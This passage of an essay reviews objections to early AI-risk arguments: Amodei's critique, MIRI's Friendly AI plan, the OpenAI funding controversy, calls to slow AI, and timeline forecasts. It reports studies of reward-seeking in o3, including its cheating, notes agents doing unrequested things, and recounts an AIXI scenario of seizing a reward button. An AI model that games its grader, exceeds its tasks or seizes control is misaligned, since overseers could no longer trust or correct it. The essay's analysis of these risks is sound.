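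The findings that survive still support Sohl-Dickstein. Anyone who expected intelligence to bring consistency should not have expected longer reasoning to make errors more scattered, or larger models' errors to stay as scattered on hard questions. But the models date from 2025, and agents now do much longer tasks. If a single uncorrected slip ruins a 100-step task, a system that slips on 1 percent of steps finishes the task 37 percent of the time, and one that slips on 0.1 percent finishes it 90 percent of the time. Developers therefore can't sell an agent that works for hours unless it keeps its errors from accumulating.

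### Amodei against the monomaniac

In 2012 Karnofsky thanked Dario Amodei for comments on a draft of his critique. In January 2026 Amodei, by then running Anthropic, published *The Adolescence of Technology*, a long essay about AI's dangers. In it he rejected the claim that AI will inevitably seek power. He wrote that one of the claim's most important hidden assumptions is that models are "monomaniacally focused on a single, coherent, narrow goal" and pursue it in a clean, calculating way.

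Anthropic's researchers found that AI models are messier than a single-minded agent. A model first learns from a huge amount of human writing and picks up a wide range of humanlike motives and characters. Later training mostly selects among these characters rather than creating a new goal from scratch. It can also teach a model *how* to do a task, so the model need not work out its methods from its goals, and those methods need not include seeking power.

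A defender of the early argument can reply that nobody ever held the position Amodei describes. This is fair about the word "narrow". A utility function can have thousands of terms, and Yudkowsky insisted in his reply to Karnofsky that human wishes are complicated, though finitely so, and he wanted to give a machine all of them. Carlsmith had also rebuilt the case for worry in 2021 while trying not to rely on a utility maximiser. But "single" and "coherent" describe what Omohundro claimed to derive, and Amodei attacked the version of the argument that most people had heard, which the early writers taught with a robot obsessed with chess, a machine that makes paperclips and a broom that fills a cauldron.

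He also accepted more of the argument than the quotation suggests. He argued that training produces many strange behaviours, and that some fraction of them will be coherent and persistent and some fraction will be destructive. This could happen without any general drive for power. A model might learn to rebel from science fiction about rebellious machines, push a moral idea to a murderous extreme, or decide that it is in a video game where the goal is to defeat everyone else. He thought a combination of intelligence, agency, coherence and poor control was plausible and dangerous enough to warrant concern. He also noted that AI systems become more coherent over long periods as they take on longer tasks. He therefore objected to the claim that a single goal is inevitable, but left open how consistent the systems will become.

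### Signs of growing consistency

Some evidence suggests that language models' preferences become more consistent as the models become more capable. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika and colleagues (2025) repeatedly asked models which of two outcomes they preferred, using a large set of outcomes, and checked whether the answers formed cycles, such as preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A. Cycles were rarer in more capable models, and a single utility function described those models' choices better.

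This result is compatible with the hot mess study, though the two appear to conflict. A chess player can know exactly which results she prefers and still blunder in a different way each time. Mazeika and colleagues measured how models choose between two described outcomes, while Hägele and colleagues measured how models fail at tasks. Mazeika and colleagues' questions also pushed the models to choose, which makes it hard to detect options that a model cannot rank, like those facing Thornley's job-seeker. And a model's stated preferences may have little influence on what it does as an agent. Even so, the trend is evidence against the hot mess hypothesis. If greater intelligence made a system harder to describe by one set of goals, its stated preferences would probably become less consistent.

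*Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark et al., 2026) tests whether a model acts to satisfy the grader scoring its work or to satisfy its users or developers, two motives that look identical in ordinary use. The researchers took versions of o3 from different stages of one reinforcement learning run that included no safety training. They taught each version that the grader wanted one thing and its users or developers wanted another. Later versions sided with the grader more often, so more reinforcement learning strengthened the undesirable motive. This is one run of one model, and safety training may change the result.

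In December 2026 van der Weij and colleagues offered a mathematical account of why this might happen, in *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics*. They predict that, for a fixed amount of computing, more varied training favours strategies that work across many environments. Suppose a company has enough computing for 1,000 training episodes. If it spreads them evenly over 10 kinds of task, a trick that helps with only one kind can earn reward in 100 episodes. With 100 kinds of task, it can earn reward in only 10. The habit of working out what the grader rewards, and doing that, can earn reward in all 1,000 episodes either way. Developers vary their training to make models more broadly useful, but on this account the variety also favours a motive that stays the same across tasks.

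If the prediction holds, training could produce the consistency that Omohundro tried to derive from economics, even if no trader ever exploits the model's inconsistencies. This consistency would come in degrees, alongside the inherited characters that Amodei describes, and o3's uneven cheating suggests that it was far from complete in 2025. The goal would also be unfamiliar. A model that seeks reward behaves well as long as its grader can tell good work from bad and the model can't tamper with the grader. Yudkowsky described the extreme case in his answer to Karnofsky, where he reported that Hutter had come to accept that AIXI, given a reward button, would kill its users and take control of the button.

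## Objections to building Friendly AI and to backing AI companies

Early proponents of the AI risk argument concluded that somebody careful should solve the problem before a careless project built a superintelligence. People who accepted every premise could still think this plan would make things worse. Some of them objected to MIRI's hope that it would build a Friendly AI itself. After 2015, critics also objected to funders and researchers backing AI companies in the hope of making them safer.

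MIRI was at first open about wanting to build a Friendly AI. In a video posted online in 2011, Yudkowsky said his job was to work out how to build one and then build it. He explained that somebody had to, and "'Someone' is us." MIRI's bylaws of early 2013 were more guarded. They allowed it to build such a machine "as necessary", and Muehlhauser hoped MIRI never would.

Yudkowsky and Muehlhauser discussed the plan that year with Karnofsky, Amodei and the AI researcher Jacob Steinhardt. In the transcript, Open Philanthropy's *A conversation about MIRI strategy*, Yudkowsky says that civilisation was not dealing with the problem, so the mission was to "just go do it". He thought the AI had to come from a project that took safety seriously from the ground up, though not necessarily from "MIRI's basement". He had little hope that a set of results could make somebody else's nearly finished AI safe.

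Steinhardt thought that the more technical work people did on safety, the later a project could add it. Amodei asked whether a vision system built from neural networks, whose inner workings nobody understood, would make the whole AI unsafe. Yudkowsky was fairly relaxed about vision but worried about the parts of an AI that rewrite it, because an error there could permanently change its purpose. He didn't believe that testing could establish even a 90 percent chance of success, since a superintelligence would operate in conditions that no test had covered. He thought a proper Friendly AI would come with a guarantee of 99.999 percent or better.

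### Philosophy on a deadline

Wei Dai, a cryptocurrency pioneer who also worked on decision theory, had argued since 2004 against MIRI's plan to build a Friendly AI. He doubted that anyone could be sure enough about philosophy to do it. In *Outside View(s) and MIRI's FAI Endgame*, Dai (2013) observed that philosophers have taken many steps in the right direction but have fully solved almost none of their significant problems. A Friendly AI would have to embody answers to several of these problems, such as what makes an outcome good and how a rational agent should decide. If the AI then controlled the future, those answers might become permanent.

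If a Friendly AI design depends on ten philosophical answers, and the team has an independent 90 percent chance of being right about each, the chance that all ten are right is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35 percent. To have a 90 percent chance of getting all ten right, the team would need about a 99 percent chance of being right about each.

Yudkowsky had written that when people tend to be optimistic and unforeseen trouble is common, the record of similar projects is a better guide than the details of the current one. Dai agreed, and asked why, by the same rule, the record of philosophy should not count against MIRI.

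One reader answered that philosophy's record looks bad only because people rename its solved problems as science. Dai replied that people could generally check the answers to those problems by proof or experiment, unlike the answers to MIRI's problems. Yudkowsky argued that the true answers to hard philosophical problems would fit on a page once the confusion was gone. Philosophers who could not agree about free will seemed to him "like entirely different sorts of creatures", so he took their failures as only weak evidence about his own chances.

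Dai pointed out that a short answer can still be hard to find. For example, whether P equals NP is a famous open question in computer science, yet its answer is a single yes or no. He could accept Yudkowsky failing and wasting his donors' money, but he was afraid that Yudkowsky would get a wrong answer and believe it was right. Yudkowsky had often said he had "solved metaethics", the question of what moral claims are about, and Dai had studied the solution and found it unconvincing.

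Another commenter thought that both men overestimated how much philosophy the job required. The commenter argued that people could build machines that pursue what their owners would want after more thought, and that leave the owners in control in the meantime. Dai answered that developers who took time to keep each new system under control would fall behind those who didn't.

The commenter's view fits later events better than Dai's. Companies have built very capable models without settling any question in metaethics, and Anthropic specifies its models' values in ordinary English. But Dai worried about wrong answers in AIs with permanent control, which these models do not yet have. He was also right that competition between developers would matter, though in 2013 he gave it as a reason that even the commenter's more modest plan would fail.

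### Whether a careful team would stop

Carl Shulman, who had written with Yudkowsky on AI risk in 2010, defended the plan before Dai's post appeared. He expected a good team to adopt very high standards of proof and to know its own limits and biases. He said one of the main reasons to keep the team small was that it could then abandon a design it could not show to be safe. Dai quoted this and asked why the team should start at all if everyone could already foresee that it would never meet its own standard.

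He also thought the work could do harm before it was finished. He expected that MIRI would have to get most of the way to general AI before it could start on many of the problems specific to Friendliness. In the meantime, someone might steal its unpublished results, and gathering 10 to 50 of the world's best researchers would probably spur competitors. He believed MIRI's current topics, such as decision theory, already brought general AI closer.

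Yudkowsky was unconvinced that anyone could reasonably expect the work to do more harm than good. Dai replied that every researcher working on general AI felt the same way about their own work. Yudkowsky answered that many attempts to do good achieve nothing, but complete backfires make the news because they are rare.

When Yudkowsky asked for an alternative, Dai suggested research on strategy, public warnings about the dangers, and work on philosophical problems that would not speed up AI. Above all, he wanted to raise human intelligence before AI was built. In 2011 he had proposed using cloning or embryo selection to produce many more people as able as the mathematician John von Neumann, and delaying AI until they had grown up. Yudkowsky had considered enhancing human intelligence in his draft for *Global Catastrophic Risks*, where he wrote that he was not confident Friendly AI was easier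 or safer, and that he might switch jobs if somebody found a good way to enhance people.

Timing is a serious weakness in Dai's alternative. A child born in 2012 under such a programme would be fourteen in 2026, so the proposal depended on slowing AI down for decades. His fear about decision theory also looks misplaced, because the systems that companies later built came from scaling up neural networks and owe little to MIRI's mathematics.

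### Dewey's ten percent

In 2017, Daniel Dewey, who led technical AI safety work at the funder Open Philanthropy, published an assessment on the EA Forum expressing doubts about MIRI's mathematical research programme. The programme, which MIRI called "highly reliable agent design", aimed to describe completely and from first principles how an AI should reason and decide. One topic was logical uncertainty, or how to assign probabilities to facts that already follow from what you know but would take too long to work out, such as a digit of pi that nobody has computed.

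Dewey thought the best case for the programme was a general one. If designers don't understand what they are building, they will make many mistakes, and in a powerful enough system even a small mistake could be catastrophic. Basic science has often proved useful in ways nobody predicted. He and his colleagues spent more than 100 hours trying to write a more detailed case, but found none that persuaded them.

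He put his doubts into rough numbers:

- He gave about 25 percent to the theory being applicable to early advanced AI at all. He knew of no case where such a complete theory had helped anyone to design or repair a working system.
- Few AI researchers supported the programme, including ones he respected. With that added, he gave about 20 percent to a mature version helping significantly if people did little other safety research.
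- He gave about 75 percent to other research being more promising, above all training AI to reason in ways that people demonstrate or approve of. This cut the chance that MIRI's programme would be very helpful to about 10 percent.

Dewey thought there was a 10 percent chance that MIRI was closer to the truth than he was, and he didn't mean that figure as a dismissal. He thought 1 percent would be too low, and he wanted somebody to fund the work because few others would. But he thought MIRI was already about the right size, while the rest of the field was growing fast.

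His use of expert opinion was uneven. He took AI researchers' lack of interest as evidence against the programme, but he explained away philosophers' lack of interest in MIRI's decision theory, which he thought was good work. He noticed this himself and defended it by saying that a few philosophers who had seriously evaluated the decision theory thought well of it, while his own technical advisers had examined the rest of the programme and were not impressed.

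Nate Soares, who by then ran MIRI, replied that he did not expect anyone to prove an AI safe line by line. He worried about early design choices that look small and are very hard to undo. His example was an early-1970s decision about how the C programming language marks the end of a piece of text, which was still causing security holes decades later.

Dewey's low estimate of the programme's applicability has held up well, since nobody builds today's leading models from a theory of ideal reasoning. His confidence in the alternative looks less justified. He had in mind systems that would reach a harmful decision only through a series of steps that people endorsed. Companies trained models on human writing and human feedback, but then trained them heavily on results. o3's cheating shows how far this training departs from what he described.

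### MIRI changes course

MIRI gave up the plan in stages. Around 2015 or 2016 it stopped aiming for a "sovereign", a machine that would act in the world on humanity's behalf, and turned to a more limited "task AI", which would do one large job, such as helping its operators prevent anyone from building a dangerous superintelligence. MIRI made this change official in a 2017 strategy update, and in 2018 it began keeping most of its new results secret by default.

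In December 2020 Soares reported that the research MIRI had started in 2017 had largely failed, and that the organisation was looking for another plan. MIRI's January 2024 strategy statement put policy and public communication ahead of research, and made its main goal an international agreement to halt progress towards AI smarter than people. According to the same statement, MIRI had set out in 2000 to bring about such AI as quickly as possible, because it assumed that a more intelligent machine would also be more moral.

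This history supports Shulman, who had said that a careful team would stop, as MIRI did. But the support is weaker than it seems, because MIRI never had a design it could have launched. Dai was worried about a team whose design looked finished but contained a mistake nobody on the team could see. Stopping at that point would be much harder, especially with a rival close behind.

MIRI also stopped for a different reason from the one Dai had given. Its staff found the technical problem too hard, whereas Dai had argued that the plan was bad even if the problem turned out to be easy.

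### The 2025 rematch

Dai reopened the question on LessWrong in 2025 because he thought people had drawn too narrow a lesson. If the plan failed only because alignment is hard, a company that believes it has solved alignment has no reason to hold back. He argued that MIRI should have rejected its plan from the start because it meant building novel and disputed philosophy into a machine. A small team could also easily miss what he called illegible safety problems, which the people in charge can't see or understand. The plan would also have put a few people in a position to seize enormous power and imposed a grave risk on a world that had not agreed to it.

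Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, conceded part of this. After rereading the old threads, he was more convinced there had been a real debate, in which people argued for simply building the AI and against strategies like enhancing human intelligence. He wrote that those strategies "now look like much better bets to me", and he thought Dai deserved some credit for having said so at the time. He didn't think Yudkowsky should lose much credit, because Yudkowsky had always given substantial weight to Dai's side.

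Habryka, however, objected to Dai's description of MIRI as wanting to build a Friendly AI "to take over the world". He had spent hours a week with MIRI's researchers for about a decade and did not recognise this description. He thought there was a huge moral difference between planning to take over the world and advising whoever is about to build a superintelligence to use it to stop others.

Jessica Taylor, who worked at MIRI from 2015 to 2017, remembered discussions there of acts as drastic as melting every graphics chip in the world. When she suggested using AI to make billions of dollars instead, she was told it had to be much bigger. She agreed that it was unclear how much of this MIRI meant to do itself. Dai changed his wording to "a world-altering Friendly AI".

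The amended wording is accurate for the years up to about 2013. In both his video and the 2013 transcript, Yudkowsky expected MIRI, or a project very much like it, to build the AI. The later period is less clear, partly because MIRI was keeping its work secret. Dai remarked that people now had to search for evidence of something everyone on LessWrong had known twelve years earlier.

The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes gave the best defence of the old plan, in a comment he described as 75 percent his honest opinion and 25 percent devil's advocacy. As he understood it, MIRI's supporters had always said that the plan was very bad and every other plan was worse, so listing its faults did not refute it. He expected any project that builds a superintelligence, even a large international laboratory, to have the same faults of improvising its philosophy, overlooking hidden dangers and putting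 a few people close to enormous power. Such a laboratory would be more legitimate, but Byrnes did not expect it to end any better.

He was just as doubtful about making people more intelligent. The world already has geniuses, and in his view they have done more to advance dangerous AI than safe AI. Producing more of them would probably speed up both kinds of work and lead to the same outcome sooner.

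Byrnes is right that a plan should be compared with its alternatives, but that doesn't answer Dai's point about knowledge. Another participant said he would want the plan carried out if a team had a real solution and had checked it repeatedly. Dai replied with an example from cryptography, where researchers have published proofs that systems were secure. Some of those systems turned out to be insecure years later because the proof relied on a false assumption, even though experts around the world had every incentive to find mistakes. A small team working fast and in secret would have far less protection against such errors, and it would be working on a problem that is much less well understood.

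Byrnes doubted that MIRI's technical work sped up the race, noting that DeepMind took a completely different technical approach. But he agreed that MIRI's talk of superintelligence probably did bring it closer. Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, first came across the idea of general AI in a talk that Yudkowsky gave in 2000, and Yudkowsky later introduced the company's founders to the investor Peter Thiel. So Dai was right to expect MIRI's activities to encourage competitors, but they did so through publicity and introductions rather than decision theory.

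### Hoffman's case against OpenAI

OpenAI began in 2015 with much the same reasoning as MIRI's old plan. In an email to Elon Musk, Sam Altman wrote that humanity could "almost definitely not" be stopped from developing AI. He concluded that it would be good for someone other than Google, which owned DeepMind, to develop it first.

Open Philanthropy granted OpenAI $30 million in March 2017. Soon afterwards, the blogger Ben Hoffman (2017) argued in *OpenAI makes humanity less safe* that people who wanted to reduce the danger from AI had funded work that increased it.

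If OpenAI's research led towards superintelligence, it would start a race. DeepMind had a comfortable lead and could have slowed down to check its work when things became dangerous. Once DeepMind had a credible rival close behind, each company would fear that the other might launch something unsafe and would have a reason to skip precautions. OpenAI's promise to share its results made this worse, because it would help people who cared less about safety catch up.

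If its research did not lead towards superintelligence, which Hoffman thought more likely, OpenAI would still draw money, talent and attention away from groups working on the real problem. Hoffman had asked many people in the field about OpenAI, and although they tried to defend it, none would say that they personally thought it had been a good idea as conceived.

Open Philanthropy's *OpenAI — General Support* (2017) presents the funder's view. The grant paid $10 million a year for three years, and Karnofsky joined OpenAI's board, where he and one other member would oversee its work on safety and governance. OpenAI had asked only for safety research funding. Open Philanthropy proposed the larger arrangement and expected most of the benefit to come from the partnership rather than the money. Karnofsky would visit about weekly and argue for more work on alignment and future policy problems.

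Open Philanthropy made the grant so large because it thought its own work would matter most if AI transformed the world within 20 years, and in that case OpenAI would probably have far more influence than any organisation that worked only on safety. It had disagreed with OpenAI's early enthusiasm for spreading AI as widely as possible, but OpenAI had since said that it might keep some technology private.

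Open Philanthropy disclosed that two of its technical advisers, Amodei and Christiano, worked at OpenAI and lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. In its published reasons, Open Philanthropy did not discuss whether a second leading company would set off a race.

Open Philanthropy correctly forecast that OpenAI could become extraordinarily influential, while Hoffman thought its research was more likely to prove irrelevant. But Hoffman's warning about what would follow if he was wrong has held up well. Geoffrey Irving moved from OpenAI to DeepMind around 2019, knowing that OpenAI had already built language models more than ten times the size of GPT-2. He told his new colleagues that they had to do better, and in 2020 he helped to start DeepMind's first large language model. In his history of DeepMind, Sebastian Mallaby writes that by this point a race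 had begun without the company realising it.

Hoffman's point about openness has held up less well, because OpenAI soon became less open. Ilya Sutskever, one of its founders, had already written in 2016 that being less open would make sense as the company got closer to building AI.

### Why few people said so in public

Hoffman's post prompted little debate about OpenAI. One of the first commenters mentioned a machine-learning researcher who worried less about superintelligence than about being murdered by people who feared it. Hoffman condemned any such violence, and much of the discussion that followed was about death threats and how the field looked to outsiders.

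In August 2020 the researcher Adam Shimi asked on LessWrong whether OpenAI's work might unintentionally increase AI risk. A former MIRI employee answered that this was hard to discuss in public. People who wanted to influence OpenAI had to consider whether criticism would make it less willing to listen. Those who knew most were close to the company and therefore careful about what they said. It might be very easy to name three OpenAI researchers who were lowering the risk, but very difficult to name three who were raising it, because of the social costs and the researchers' personal safety.

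He also thought the question was unclear without a baseline. If OpenAI vanished, its staff would go elsewhere, and some might do more harm there. On balance, he believed OpenAI had improved, and he encouraged people who took safety seriously to consider working for it.

These are decent reasons for caution, but at least one reader acted on a worse one. Richard Ngo, who worked at DeepMind and later at OpenAI, found in 2026 that he had strongly downvoted Shimi's post. He thinks he did so because he was scared that the community would alienate OpenAI, and he said the discovery horrified him.

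### Ngo's retrospective

Ngo made this confession in a long series about the past decade of alignment research. He argued that people who set out to advance safety faster than capability had mostly done the reverse. The second part, *What just happened?* (Ngo, 2026), described how this happened at each of the three leading companies.

At OpenAI, Amodei pushed to scale up from GPT-1 to GPT-2 and then GPT-3, partly because he thought safety research needed models that could discuss human values. Christiano and others developed reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare a model's answers and training rewards the kind they prefer. Several researchers who cared about safety joined WebGPT, a project to let a model browse the internet, in part because looking things up might make a model more honest. ChatGPT reused much of WebGPT's code, and ChatGPT's launch in 2022 brought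 many billions of dollars into the field.

At DeepMind, Irving followed the company's first large language model with Sparrow, a chatbot trained on human feedback. Amodei and other former OpenAI staff founded Anthropic, whose first paper presented building a general-purpose assistant as a way to study alignment.

Researchers disagree about how much the feedback training mattered. Christiano has argued that ChatGPT would have had a similar effect if OpenAI had simply trained it on examples of good conversations. Ngo replied that, in OpenAI's own results, raters preferred a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained with feedback to one more than 100 times as large trained on examples. Beth Barnes, the founder of METR, cautioned that this comparison probably exaggerates the difference, because the smaller model had learned to please those particular raters.

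Many researchers also justified speeding up with the idea of an overhang, a stock of unused resources that could produce a sudden jump. Suppose chips are the only real limit on AI and their supply grows at a fixed rate. If companies hold back for five years, they can then use five years' worth of extra chips at once, and progress that might have been gradual becomes abrupt. Under these assumptions, scaling up early makes progress smoother without changing the level AI eventually reaches.

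The overhang argument fails if research takes time and builds on earlier research, because starting early then makes all later progress come sooner. Ngo noted that people used the argument to defend speeding up algorithms, investment and public awareness in turn, each time assuming that something else would remain the limit. Some of the same people now take seriously the possibility that AI could improve itself rapidly without any new chips. If they are right, chips were never the fixed limit that the argument depended on.

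Ngo also thought that Open Philanthropy had underestimated how much its $30 million grant to OpenAI mattered. Donors had pledged $1 billion, so the grant looked like about 3 percent of the total. According to TechCrunch, only about $133 million of donations arrived, which makes the grant more than a fifth of the total.

He objected that people who produce the opposite of what they intend, and whose community doesn't hold them to account, should not have great power. He did not claim to know that faster progress had been bad for the world. He credited Hoffman with making many of the same points years earlier, and said that the wider community had hardly noticed him.

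### Whether it would have happened anyway

The main reply to both Hoffman and Ngo is that somebody else would have built these systems. Ngo accepted part of this reply: he thinks the journalist Karen Hao, who argues that large language models of this kind could only have come from OpenAI, underestimates how much falling hardware costs would have contributed anyway. One commenter added that advancing capability was easier than advancing alignment, so any effort to draw attention to general AI would have led some people to race towards it. On that view, it isn't clear that a better course was available.

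Other commenters defended the safety-minded companies. They said that Anthropic had produced good alignment research, probably more than whichever company would otherwise have been in its position, and that its leaders take the danger of an AI takeover seriously. Ngo himself praised its early research on how neural networks work internally and its decision not to release Claude before ChatGPT. The head of Anthropic's scalable oversight team, which studies how people can supervise AI on tasks they can't easily check, objected to the distinction between alignment and capability research and thought that restricting which questions researchers may ask is contrary to good science.

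A member of the Alignment of Complex Systems group in Prague said that in early 2023 the group discussed how much language models might gain from a place to write out intermediate thoughts, along with other ideas that would make them more capable. The group published none of this and worked on theory instead. He said it got almost no credit for holding back, and for some time it struggled to find money and keep its staff. He also observed that Daniel Kokotajlo, the field's best-known example of integrity, became well known by joining OpenAI and then leaving, and that someone who had refused to join would have had trouble getting noticed.

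Ngo answered that if two groups are each doing something harmful, and the harm would still have happened without either one of them, both are morally responsible. That may be right, but it doesn't establish Hoffman's claim that OpenAI made people less safe than they would otherwise have been. Nobody has a good estimate of how much later an equivalent of ChatGPT would have arrived without OpenAI, or of how well anyone would have used the extra time. There is strong evidence that OpenAI intensified a race, but much weaker evidence that the world is worse off overall. Whether it is depends on how much you think the companies' safety research is worth.

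The benefits that Open Philanthropy hoped for are also hard to find. It had planned to ask whether the partnership made a concrete difference to OpenAI's activities. OpenAI's board tried to remove Altman in November 2023, after Karnofsky had left the board, but Altman was back within days.

The strategy of backing AI companies is being tried again. In September 2026 Christiano joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that controls the company. The board's safety and security committee is part of the foundation. A critic commenting on his *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI nonprofit board* wrote that affiliation with OpenAI had led safety researchers, including both of them, "to behave in low-integrity ways". *Did the alignment community underestimate its power*, a LessWrong reply, quotes Ngo's list of current mistakes, which includes trusting Anthropic too much, just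 as people once trusted OpenAI.

### Whether anyone could slow AI down

MIRI's plan and the case for OpenAI both assumed that nobody could stop or seriously delay AI. Katja Grace, who runs the research group AI Impacts, challenged that assumption in a December 2022 essay. She complained that people who feared that AI might kill everyone had hardly considered slowing it down, and tended to treat the idea as hopeless or extreme. Yet societies have held back many valuable technologies, including human cloning, genetic modification of people and much of nuclear power, sometimes without any treaty.

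She also doubted that AI was an arms race, since a race is only worth winning if the winner survives. Suppose a company values the future at 100 if it wins, 60 if its rival wins and 0 if everyone dies. If both race, there is a 40 percent risk that everyone dies, and otherwise each is equally likely to win. The expected value of racing is then 0.6 × 80 = 48. If the company drops out and its rival uses the extra time to cut the risk to 10 percent, the expected value is 0.9 × 60 = 54, so even a purely selfish company does better by dropping out. The result depends heavily on how bad each side thinks losing would be. If the company values a rival's victory at only 20, racing is better, because it gives 36 and dropping out gives 18.

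Grace's position has become much more respectable. MIRI has made a halt its main goal. In 2026, more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter, "Pacing The Frontier", asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Highlights From The Discourse On The Hugging Face Incident*, the signatories included the chief scientists of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, five of Anthropic's seven co-founders, and eventually Amodei. Few people in 2022 would have expected those names on such a letter, which counts in favour of Grace's claim that the idea deserved serious attention.

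It is less informative about whether slowing AI is feasible. The signatories asked for the means to slow down later, and METR found that capabilities at Anthropic were meanwhile advancing at about twice their earlier rate. This request is consistent with Shulman's argument, which Ngo quotes but doubts. Shulman holds that a pause will do much more good close to the point of danger, and that a voluntary pause too early could use up the willingness to pause when it matters.

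## Objections about when advanced AI would arrive

Objections about timing concern only how urgent the problem is, but they are useful to compare with the other objections because they came from opposite sides. Some critics said advanced AI was too distant to worry about. Others, above all Yudkowsky, said the field's own forecasts placed its arrival too late. People who worked on AI risk dismissed both groups of critics, although the two groups could not both have been right.

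### Too distant to worry about

In *Artificial intelligence is a tool, not a threat*, published in November 2014, the roboticist Rodney Brooks wrote that it was a mistake to worry that malevolent AI would be developed in the next few hundred years. He thought people were confusing real progress on one part of intelligence with progress on the whole. With deep learning, a machine could recognize a cat in a picture, but in his view it still had no goals of its own and no understanding of the world.

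In September 2016 Oren Etzioni, who then ran the Allen Institute for AI, reported in *MIT Technology Review* that he had asked fellows of the main American AI association when superintelligence would arrive. Of the 80 who answered, none expected it within ten years, 7.5 percent expected it in 10 to 25 years, 67.5 percent said it would take more than 25 years, and 25 percent said never. Etzioni concluded that superintelligence was beyond the foreseeable horizon. Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell replied in the same magazine that the case for worry had never depended on superintelligence being close.

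In *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall*, published in March 2022, the psychologist Gary Marcus argued that getting better at predicting the next word is different from understanding, and that the gains from ever-larger neural networks might already be running out. He wanted researchers to combine networks with older programs that manipulate symbols.

Gary Marcus's 2022 warning that deep learning was hitting a wall has proved the least accurate of these objections. Three years later, AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and by 2026 they were producing groundbreaking mathematics. His proposed remedy, combining neural networks with symbolic methods, looks better, since today's models routinely write and run ordinary programs to check their work.

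Brooks's few hundred years have barely begun, so his forecast has not strictly failed, but his reasons are easier to judge. Successors to the networks that recognised cats now carry out research tasks lasting hours, and some of OpenAI's agents have done things that nobody asked for. It is debatable whether such agents have goals of their own, but they would have surprised Brooks's readers in 2014 much more than Bostrom's readers.

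### Matthews changes his mind

Few sceptics have explained publicly how they went wrong. Dylan Matthews, then a journalist at Vox, attended a conference of effective altruists in 2015 and was surprised by how much of it was about AI. He wrote an article saying he feared that speculation about a technology that did not exist was distracting the movement from the world's poorest people and from animals. Most of the effective altruists he knew thought the article was very bad. Matthews found the blogger Scott Alexander's rebuttal the most persuasive, but he still believed his article had a point.

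Matthews (2026), in *The AI people have been right a lot*, called it "extremely, extremely obvious" that he had been wrong. He blamed two rules of thumb, one of which was that mainstream institutions would be reacting if AI were such a big deal. Computer scientists would be issuing joint warnings, as climate scientists do, and insurers and banks would be preparing for a shock. None of this was happening, so he inferred that there was little to worry about. He now thinks these institutions are worse at predicting the future than he had assumed, or have less reason to try. In 2012, Karnofsky had drawn a similar inference from the silence of experts.

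His other rule was to distrust anything that required several leaps of imagination. He could take self-driving cars seriously because companies were already testing them, but in the summer of 2015 the case for expecting a machine that could outwit people relied on much abstract reasoning and extrapolation. Matthews still considers that kind of reasoning treacherous, though he thinks it worked "shockingly well" in this case.

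He conceded that he had been wrong to dismiss the possibility that AI would improve quickly and matter enormously. The people he had met in 2015 disagreed about how dangerous AI was, and he did not say that he should have adopted any one of their views. He now works for Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), which is part of the community he criticised. His original complaint was also about priorities, and progress in AI does not by itself settle it. Someone can accept that AI matters enormously and still doubt that donations in 2015 could do much about it.

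### Biological anchors

The most influential forecast from inside the field was Ajeya Cotra's, which she wrote for Open Philanthropy in 2020. She wanted to know when somebody could afford to train "transformative" AI, which she defined as software that would speed up the growth of the world economy about tenfold, as the Industrial Revolution did. Her method had four steps:

1. Estimate how much computation it would take to train such a system, using biology as a guide. Cotra made several estimates, which she called anchors. Some started from the computation in a human brain and depended on whether the system had to learn tasks lasting seconds or years. Another added up the computation in all animals' nervous systems over the course of evolution.
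2. Weight the anchors by plausibility. According to Epoch AI, Cotra spread 90 percent of her probability across them and kept 10 percent for the possibility that all of them were much too low.
3. Project the "effective" computation available for the largest training run each year. This depends on how much companies will spend, how much computation a dollar buys, and how far better algorithms reduce the amount needed.
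4. Find the year when the projection reaches the requirement.

Cotra's *Draft report on AI timelines* (2020) estimated a 10 percent chance of advanced AI by 2031, 50 percent by 2052 and almost 80 percent by 2100, according to *Biological Anchors*, Alexander's 2022 review on Astral Codex Ten. Cotra asked readers not to spread striking charts from the report because its conclusions did not yet reflect Open Philanthropy's "institutional view".

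In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, Yudkowsky (2021) used an imaginary dialogue to attack the practice of forecasting AI's arrival from comparisons with biology. The dialogue opens with the roboticist Hans Moravec, who estimated in 1988 that a brain performs about 10 trillion operations a second. Moravec expected supercomputers to reach that speed by about 2010 and strong AI to arrive with them. Supercomputers reached it two years early, but strong AI did not arrive with them.

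Yudkowsky explained the failure by saying that AI's arrival date depends on three quantities: how much computing power exists, how much researchers know about building minds, and how much computing power they need given what they know. Moravec could graph only the first. Comparing a machine with a brain does not supply the other two, because machines and brains use computation so differently. Similarly, nobody expects AI to arrive once computers can draw the roughly 20 watts that a brain uses.

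He also argued that forecasts based on the methods known today will usually be too late, because researchers keep learning and look for the easiest route to their goal. His imaginary opponents reply that the model already allows for better algorithms, which halve the computation needed every two or three years. He suggested that an adjustable number like this had let the model produce a date 30 years away, the traditional distance for AI forecasts.

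### Where the forecast went wrong

That adjustable number was the main source of error. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors*, a retrospective from February 2026, drew on John Crox's 2025 comparison of the model's inputs with real data. Cotra had been close on spending and the price of computation, so she had more or less foreseen the huge investment in data centres. But she had expected better algorithms to make training about 30 percent more efficient each year, and the real figure was about 200 percent. Because of this and smaller errors in the same direction, the model projected that effective computation would grow 3.6-fold a year, when it actually grew 10.7-fold.

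Suppose that transformative AI needs a trillion times the effective computation of the largest training run in 2020, and that effective computation grows at a constant rate. Small differences in that rate would then greatly change when transformative AI arrives.

| Assumption | Growth per year | Years needed | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth as forecast | 3.6-fold | 21.6 | about 2042 |
| Forecast corrected for algorithms only | 8.3-fold | 13.1 | about 2033 |
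| Growth as measured | 10.7-fold | 11.7 | about 2032 |

Cotra's own median was later than the date in the first row, partly because she expected spending to grow more slowly in later decades. But correcting one input removes most of the gap between the first and last rows.

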